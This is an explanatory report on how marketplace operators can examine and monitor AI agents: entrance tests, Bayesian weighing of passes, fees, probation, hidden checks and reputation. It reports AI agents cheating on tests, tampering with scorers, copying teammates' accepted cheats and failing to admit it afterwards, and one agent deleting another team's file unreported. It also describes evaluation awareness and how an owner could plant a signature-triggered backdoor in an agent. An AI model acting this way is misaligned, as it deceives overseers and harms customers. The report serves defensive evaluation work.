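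Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer models did better than Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was due to improved training or awareness of being evaluated. An entry examination makes this problem worse because the agent usually has to ask to take it, and so already knows it is being tested.

### Behaviour that questioning can't find

A dishonest developer can go further and hide behaviour that no amount of questioning will reveal. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank hires an outside company to train a program that approves or rejects loan applications. The bank tests the program on new applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor, a hidden mechanism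 that lets it turn any rejection into an approval by changing a few insignificant digits in the application.

One version uses digital signatures. The company keeps a secret key and adds a signature check to the classifier. The check treats one part of every application as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the backdoor gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise the original classifier answers. The bank can't produce a valid signature without the secret key, so its test applications never set off the backdoor. Even if the trigger were just a random 128-bit code, an examiner who tried a billion codes a second would need about 10²² years to try them all.

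The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. They are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and modern cryptography depends on them. The proof also assumes that the examiner has realistic computing power and can only submit inputs and read the outputs. Under those conditions, a malicious trainer can add such a backdoor whatever the training method, and the examiner can't find any input on which the altered classifier and the original disagree.

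Somebody who read the program might notice the signature check, because Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it. They give another construction that stays hidden even from someone who fully inspects the trained network and its training data. In this construction, the trainer follows the agreed method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. The proof that it stays hidden covers only a particular way of training a simple network, and it relies on a stronger assumption, that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve.

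These theorems are about classifiers, not agents that work over many steps, but the signature version would be easy to build into an agent because an agent is partly ordinary software. Its owner could add a few lines of code that pay a false invoice whenever an incoming message carries a valid signature. The agent would do honest work throughout the examination, and a protected-hardware proof would confirm only that this software had run unaltered.

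Examinations could still find ordinary misconduct. A backdoor stays hidden only because it does nothing on almost every input. An agent that leaks data once in every hundred jobs misbehaves far more often, so a long enough test could catch it if it behaved the same way during the test. The proof also doesn't show that backdoors are common.

Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't require finding the backdoor. The user adds small random changes to each input and averages the classifier's answers, so that one tiny alteration no longer flips the result. The defence works only if the user knows roughly how large the attacker's alterations can be. A marketplace might try something similar by rewording messages before an agent reads them. Rewording would break a signature hidden in the exact characters, but it could also damage order numbers and names.

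### What tests of conduct can still reveal

Many agents misbehave in tests without any secret trigger, which gives an examiner something to measure. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One benchmark measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

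Cheating rates for 20 models ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% of runs. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 in the table below comes from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last two columns show how often each model would complete a test without cheating if its risk of cheating were the same and independent in every run.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Chance of 10 clean runs | Chance of 100 clean runs |
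|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 92% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 66% | 2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 43% | 0.02% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 13% | under 0.01% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Ten well-designed tasks would expose the worst of these models almost every time, which is far more than the question about bank details could do. Gemini 4 Neon would still pass in about two sittings out of five. An operator who required 100 clean runs would reject even the best model more than half the time.

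The differences between the top and bottom of the list are much too large to be luck. Memorised answers are also an unlikely explanation, because Gray Swan keeps its items private to keep them out of training data. A high rate counts against a model whatever the cause, but a low rate could mean that the model is honest or that it recognises tests.

Operators worried about theft may wonder whether a deleted file matters. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the argument that it does, because the same tendency will show up when the stakes are higher. This is plausible, but Gray Swan's rates can't establish it, because they come from ordinary tasks.

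The examiner also needs to see what the agent did. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in AISI's cybersecurity tests tried to cheat at least occasionally, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When asked afterwards, the models often failed to admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because its monitor may miss some cases. An examination that collects only final answers, or asks agents to report their own offences, would miss many more. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) also reports that several of the properties that let monitors catch agents are weakening.

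### The same model in different surroundings

Instructions alone can greatly change a model's cheating rate. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions and checked all 1,518 runs. Cheating fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% under the strictest, which listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Even then, eight models passed some tasks by cheating, and four cheated more when told not to. If an operator opens its examination with a stern warning, the results may therefore not show how agents behave for customers who give no such warning.

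Other agents can have an even larger effect. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each model session as an agent. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit a particular test and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code specifically to pass the faulty test.

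When agents running on gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared file that showed each teammate's earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. If the same rates held in every run, this model would complete ten runs without cheating about 48% of the time when tested alone, and practically never after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

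The change had at least two likely causes. A teammate's code showed the agent how to pass a test that no honest program could pass, and the label suggested that the cheat was allowed. In one experiment, agents copied an accepted cheat 96% of the time, and still copied it 68% of the time when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests.

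The evidence on how long the effect lasts is mixed. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted were more likely to cheat on a new problem later in the same conversation (70% versus 32%). When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, where cheating had spread from neighbour to neighbour on one problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next.

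Models also differ in how they respond to an accepted cheat. Seeing one raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1 but only from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in this experiment and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This is evidence that it resists one kind of pressure, but it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs, so a clean record in one setting doesn't guarantee the same in another. Vaid mentions a different study in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

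All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with a single faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. The 94% rate should therefore not be expected in other work, such as among bookkeeping agents who see a colleague falsify accounts. But a marketplace where agents can see each other's accepted work is more like the team condition than the solitary one, and an entry examination normally tests each agent alone. Vaid recommends that evaluators let agents see the graded work of others. An operator could do this by giving applicants a shared record containing an accepted cheat in some tasks, then checking whether they copy, ignore or report the cheat.

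## How should an operator weigh a pass and check it afterwards?

Every examination lets some bad agents through, even one that tests conduct as well as competence. An operator therefore has to decide how far to trust an agent that has passed and how to catch its mistakes once it is at work.

### How much a pass should raise confidence

Suppose 60% of applicants are competent and 90% of those pass, but so do 5% of the incompetent ones. Out of 1,000 applicants, 540 competent agents and 20 incompetent ones get in. The chance that an agent with a pass is competent is

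540 / (540 + 20) ≈ 96%

This is Bayes' rule, which combines what the operator believed beforehand with how often each kind of agent passes. If a lookup table then circulates and 80% of the incompetent agents pass, the chance becomes

540 / (540 + 320) ≈ 63%

The operator would have been 60% sure without any examination at all.

A failure is also weaker evidence of incompetence after the leak. Before the leak, 60 of the 440 agents that fail are competent, or 14%. Afterwards it is 60 of 140, or 43%, because the same 60 competent agents still fail while most of the incompetent ones now pass.

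The operator can't see these percentages, but it can see its overall pass rate, which rises from 56% to 86% in this example. That rise might only mean that a better model has come out, so the operator may want to give some recent passers new questions before drawing a conclusion. It can also estimate the false-pass rate by entering agents it knows to be weak. This estimate covers only agents that don't cheat, and faulty marking can distort it. Zhu and colleagues found benchmark flaws that misstated agents' performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

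### Retakes under new names

A 5% false-pass rate applies to one attempt. If an incompetent applicant can create 20 free identities and luck decides each attempt afresh, the chance of at least one pass is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

An agent that lacks a skill required in every sitting would keep failing, so the real figure could be lower. But the effect on the marketplace can still be severe. Suppose 600 competent owners enter one agent each and 400 incompetent owners enter 20 identities each. Then 540 good agents pass, along with 400 (5%) of the 8,000 bad ones. Only 57% of the admitted agents are competent, a lower share than after the leak, even though no questions were stolen.

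Twenty identities is a modest number. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, a security company's account of finding the site's database open in January 2026, reports that about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents per person. The site set no limit on how fast anyone could register, and Nolan (2026) reports in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that a Wiz researcher said he could have registered a million agents in minutes. With 88 attempts and a 5% chance of passing each time, an owner would pass at least once about 99% of the time and would get four or five agents admitted on average.

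People may hold these identities unevenly, which the average doesn't show. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied registrations on three blockchains under ERC-8004, the proposed blockchain standard for agents. On Ethereum, the top 1% of wallets owned 58.5% of the agents. Most registrations on the three blockchains were placeholders, and only 3% to 15% had a valid registration file with a live service behind it.

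### Fees, deposits and accountable owners

An operator can charge a fee for each sitting. At $5 a sitting, an applicant with a 5% chance of passing needs 20 attempts on average and so pays $100 per pass, while a competent agent with a 90% chance pays about $5.56. If a table of cached answers raises the weak agent's chance to 80%, its average cost falls to $6.25, so a fee deters lucky guessing much better than it deters cheats who already have the answers.

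A refundable deposit is easier on honest owners. If the operator holds $50 per agent and returns it after 100 satisfactory jobs, an honest owner loses only the use of the money, while someone with 20 identities must put up $1,000 and risks losing it. But the operator decides who forfeits the deposit, and it has a financial interest in that decision.

An operator can also tie every agent to an accountable owner, a person or company whose identity it has checked, and count attempts per owner. Xiong and colleagues recommend a similar rule for reputation scores, capping the influence of each owner instead of each address. A cheat can still borrow or buy other people's identities, but extra identities are no longer free. A limit per owner can also hurt honest users. Part of the concentration on Ethereum comes from platforms that register agents for their customers, and under a strict limit such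 a platform would count as one owner with thousands of retakes.

All of these measures shut some people out. Five dollars may matter to a student who wants to try out an agent, even if it is trivial for a company. Requiring a payment card or identity document is an obstacle for people who have neither. Some owners also have good reasons to stay anonymous.

Such barriers can get high on crowdsourcing platforms, where people do small online tasks for pay. Many requesters accept only workers with a long record of approved tasks. *Quantifying and Avoiding Unfair Qualification Labour in Crowdsourcing* (2021) estimates that building that record takes almost 200 hours. Its preferred remedy is to open an initial task to nearly everyone and keep the people who do it well. An operator of an agent marketplace could do the same with small first jobs.

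### Small first jobs

An agent that passed the leaked examination has a 63% chance of being competent. Suppose the operator gives it five small jobs and checks the results, and that competent agents complete 90% of such jobs and incompetent ones 50%. A perfect record is then

(0.9 / 0.5)⁵ ≈ 19

times as likely from a competent agent, which raises the operator's confidence from 63% to about 97%. Five checked jobs have restored everything the leak destroyed, as long as the jobs are new.

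About 41% of competent agents would fail at least one of five jobs, so the operator shouldn't expel an agent for a single failure. Four successes out of five raise confidence only to about 78%, so a few more small jobs would be the natural next step.

Probation is less useful against a dishonest agent, which can do small jobs well to qualify for a large one. A limit on the value of each job at least caps the loss. *AgentValve* (2026) points out that a reputation score sets no such cap, so a buyer that pays on the basis of a high score alone may risk any amount. The operator should raise the limit slowly enough that an agent always has more to lose, in deposit and future income, than it could take from the next job.

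### Known-answer jobs hidden among real work

After probation, an operator can hide jobs with known answers among the real ones. Crowdsourcing researchers call these gold questions. If one job in 20 is a hidden check and a bad agent fails half of its checks, each job has a 1 in 40 chance of exposing the agent:

1/20 × 1/2 = 1/40

The first failure therefore comes after 40 jobs on average. By then the agent has done about 38 real jobs and, if it fails those at the same rate, botched 19 of them. About one bad agent in ten lasts more than 90 jobs. Rare misconduct takes far longer to find. An agent that mishandles one job in 100 would last 2,000 jobs on average.

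If an operator checks one job in 20, a good agent that gets 90% of its jobs right will fail its first check after 200 jobs on average. An operator that expelled agents for one failure would therefore eventually lose nearly all of them. It could instead suspend any agent that fails at least four of its last ten checks. A single set of ten checks would catch 83% of the bad agents and wrongly suspend about 1% of the good ones, but it would take 200 jobs to complete.

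Checking more often at the start shortens the wait. Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021), in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, spaced early checks by the Fibonacci sequence (1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 and so on) and later settled on one task in 20. With that schedule, the bad agent in the example fails its first check after about three jobs instead of 40. An operator should vary which jobs are checked, because an agent that knew the schedule could behave well only on those jobs.

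Hidden checks also bring back the problem of cached answers, because a job that turns up twice is probably a check. If the operator has 200 checks, the harvesting formula predicts that a group of 100 agents that compares notes will have seen about 80% of them after 64 jobs each. *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (Checco, Bates and Demartini) shows that colluding workers can exploit a small set of checks in this way. The best source of new checks is probably the marketplace's own finished work. The operator can take a job whose correct result it knows, change the data, and send it out under another customer's name.

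### Re-examination and reputation

A change of model is an obvious reason to retest an agent. Mittal would also discard the evidence from its past jobs. If the owner conceals the change, hidden checks may still reveal it.

Re-examination needn't be as long as the original test. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) describes repeated tests of a data-analysis agent with tens of thousands of monthly users. When a program chose each question based on the agent's earlier answers, the score from 200 questions, or 38.5% of the full test, was on average within about one percentage point of the full score. She and Lin nevertheless adopted fixed sets of questions with a balanced range of difficulty, because these were simpler to run. Fixed sets make sense for a company testing its own agent, but if a marketplace used them, outsiders would have only a short list of questions to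 memorise.

Customers' ratings cost the operator almost nothing and cover real work, but they are very easy to fake if anyone can leave one. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of ERC-8004 reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as probably belonging to coordinated groups, because their wallets had first received money from a common source. This method could also flag unrelated people who used the same source. But at least 98.7% of the reviews contained no evidence of a payment or a task, and a single top rating, which cost less than six cents to post, was enough to lift the typical rated agent above 90 out of 100.

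They recommend accepting only reviews that point to a real transaction, using the median instead of the mean, and making influence more expensive as the stakes rise. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tried a related approach on 66 million payments by agents. Its ratings follow payments outward from businesses a buyer already trusts. Payments between fake accounts add little to their ratings unless money also reaches them from the trusted group. In simulations with 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost 20% of everything those buyers had spent, and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that compares buyers' tastes.

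Even honest ratings have limits. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, 2026) argues that competence at one kind of task doesn't reliably carry over to another, and proposes separate records for each. A good record in fixing bugs would then not count as evidence of skill in security audits. New agents have no record, and Mittal concedes that reputation systems can entrench whoever arrived first.

### What crowdsourcing shows about people

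Researchers have studied entrance tests and continuing checks for longer with human workers than with agents. *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing* (2018), a survey, cites evidence that entrance tests identify unprepared workers and so improve the results. *Exploring Effectiveness of Inter-Microtask Qualification Tests in Crowdsourcing* (Morinaga, Saito and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in which workers who took a difficult test were more accurate afterwards on both easy and hard tasks. Workers with Amazon's "Masters" status did well on the easy task, but on the hard one they were less accurate than people who had passed a test.

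Hettiachchi and colleagues directly compared checks made at different times. Workers drew boxes around faces in photographs and were scored on how closely their boxes matched the correct ones.

| Checks | Average score out of 100 | Quality as workers did more tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.7 | Declined |
| At the start only | 75.5 | Declined |
| Throughout | 75.5 | Steady |
| Frequent at first, then occasional | 75.7 | Steady |

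The averages are almost identical, so the case for continuing checks rests on the decline over time. Workers in this experiment also saw the correct boxes after each check, so some of the benefit may have come from learning rather than from being monitored.

A larger study, *A Glimpse Far into the Future* (Hata, Krishna and colleagues, 2016), found much less decline among people who wrote questions and answers about images, some of them for months. A worker's accuracy on the first five tasks predicted accuracy on the last tenth of their tasks with an average error of 3.4 percentage points, compared with 6.9 points when every worker was assumed to be average. The error fell to 1.4 points with the first 200 tasks and a fitted learning curve.

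Each of those tasks asked for 14 questions with answers, so five tasks produced 70 question-answer pairs of real work, far more than a typical entrance test requires. The prediction also covers only people who completed at least 200 tasks, which leaves out everyone who gave up early.

In a separate experiment, Hata and colleagues hid three checks in every set of 58 questions. They wrote 11,290 different checks so that workers couldn't memorise them, and used each about three times on average. Some workers had to get 96% of recent checks right and others only 70%, but this made no significant difference to their accuracy. When workers could see their rating and the 96% requirement, 200 out of 267 stopped working after falling below it. The strict standard seems to have worked by driving weaker workers away rather than making them more careful. An agent is unlikely to leave out of discouragement,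 so an operator would have to remove one that falls below the standard.

None of these studies compares an entrance test with hidden checks under otherwise equal conditions. They suggest that a hard test is worth having and that a sample of early work predicts later quality well, at least for people who stay. Early work is probably a weaker guide with agents because, unlike a person, an agent may be running on a different model a month later, or may have picked up cheating from other agents. Continuing checks therefore matter more for agents than they did for the people in these studies.

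### Do agents' test scores predict their work?

The most direct evidence on agents comes from programming. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of public software projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. But maintainers are inconsistent judges. They accepted only 68% of 47 human-written changes that the projects had already adopted, so METR reports its scores relative to that figure. A pass therefore overstates how much of an agent's work is usable, but an agent with a higher score might still be the better one to hire.

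Studies of live products disagree on whether better test scores go with better results. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) compares successive versions of a deployed support agent and finds that versions that failed fewer simulated conversations also got better ratings from real customers. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) compares test scores with live experiments on a code-editing model, which is not an agent, and finds no association that remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The analysis covered a limited selection of experiments, so it doesn't rule out a link. Both companies were testing their own products and had no reason to cheat, so an operator examining unfamiliar agents should expect a weaker link than the support team found.

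A competition for industrial maintenance agents shows that scores on one test can be a poor guide even to scores on another. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) compares teams' scores on public and hidden tasks. For planning, the rank correlation was 0.69 across 20 teams. For carrying out the plans, it was −0.13 across 13 teams, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The leader on the public tasks in that track scored 73% on them and 45% on the hidden ones.

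But each set had only 11 tasks. The score of an agent with a true success rate of 55% would typically move by about 21 points between two such sets through luck alone. Every team also had to use the same underlying model, so the real differences between the teams may have been small. The result is therefore stronger evidence against short tests than against tests in general.

In *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues argue that benchmarks should be judged by how well their rankings hold up on new tasks, but acknowledge that there is not yet enough evidence to confirm this. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the case-study teams evaluated their agents without a benchmark set, using live experiments, user feedback and monitoring instead.

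An operator with hidden checks can collect its own evidence about the examination by comparing each agent's score with its later results. The comparison will make the examination look worse than it is, because the agents that failed never started work. The operator could let a few of them do small, capped jobs to see whether rejecting them was right.

The operator could also set the pass mark relative to a reference agent's score on the same questions. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) finds, across eight benchmarks, that rankings hold up better than absolute scores when the tasks change, and a fixed pass mark depends on the absolute score.

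### The four methods compared

The last column of the table refers to evidence that the method separates good agents from bad ones.

| Method | What a pass shows | Cheapest way to fake it | Cost to the operator | Errors against honest agents | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static pool | The examinee had the right answers, worked out or stored | Copy a shared table of answers | Low at first, high if the operator keeps replacing questions | Few, mostly from ambiguous questions and strict answer formats | Strong that leaks inflate scores, mixed on whether scores predict work |
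| Generated items | The examinee has a method for these types of question | Write a script for the templates, or relay the questions | Moderate to design, very low per sitting | Some, from uneven difficulty and from models that refuse garbled text | Good that scripts beat simple templates, little on more varied ones |
| Interactive probe | The examinee, or a system helping it, can follow a task as it changes | Relay each round to a stronger model | High per sitting | More, from time limits, early slips and variation between runs | Thin for admission tests, better for benchmarks |
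| Capability attestation | A particular signer vouched for a particular claim | Find a lenient signer, or swap the model after an honest test | Low to check, because the signer pays for any testing | Mainly agents whose owners can't get or afford a trusted signer | Strong for the signatures, very weak for competence |
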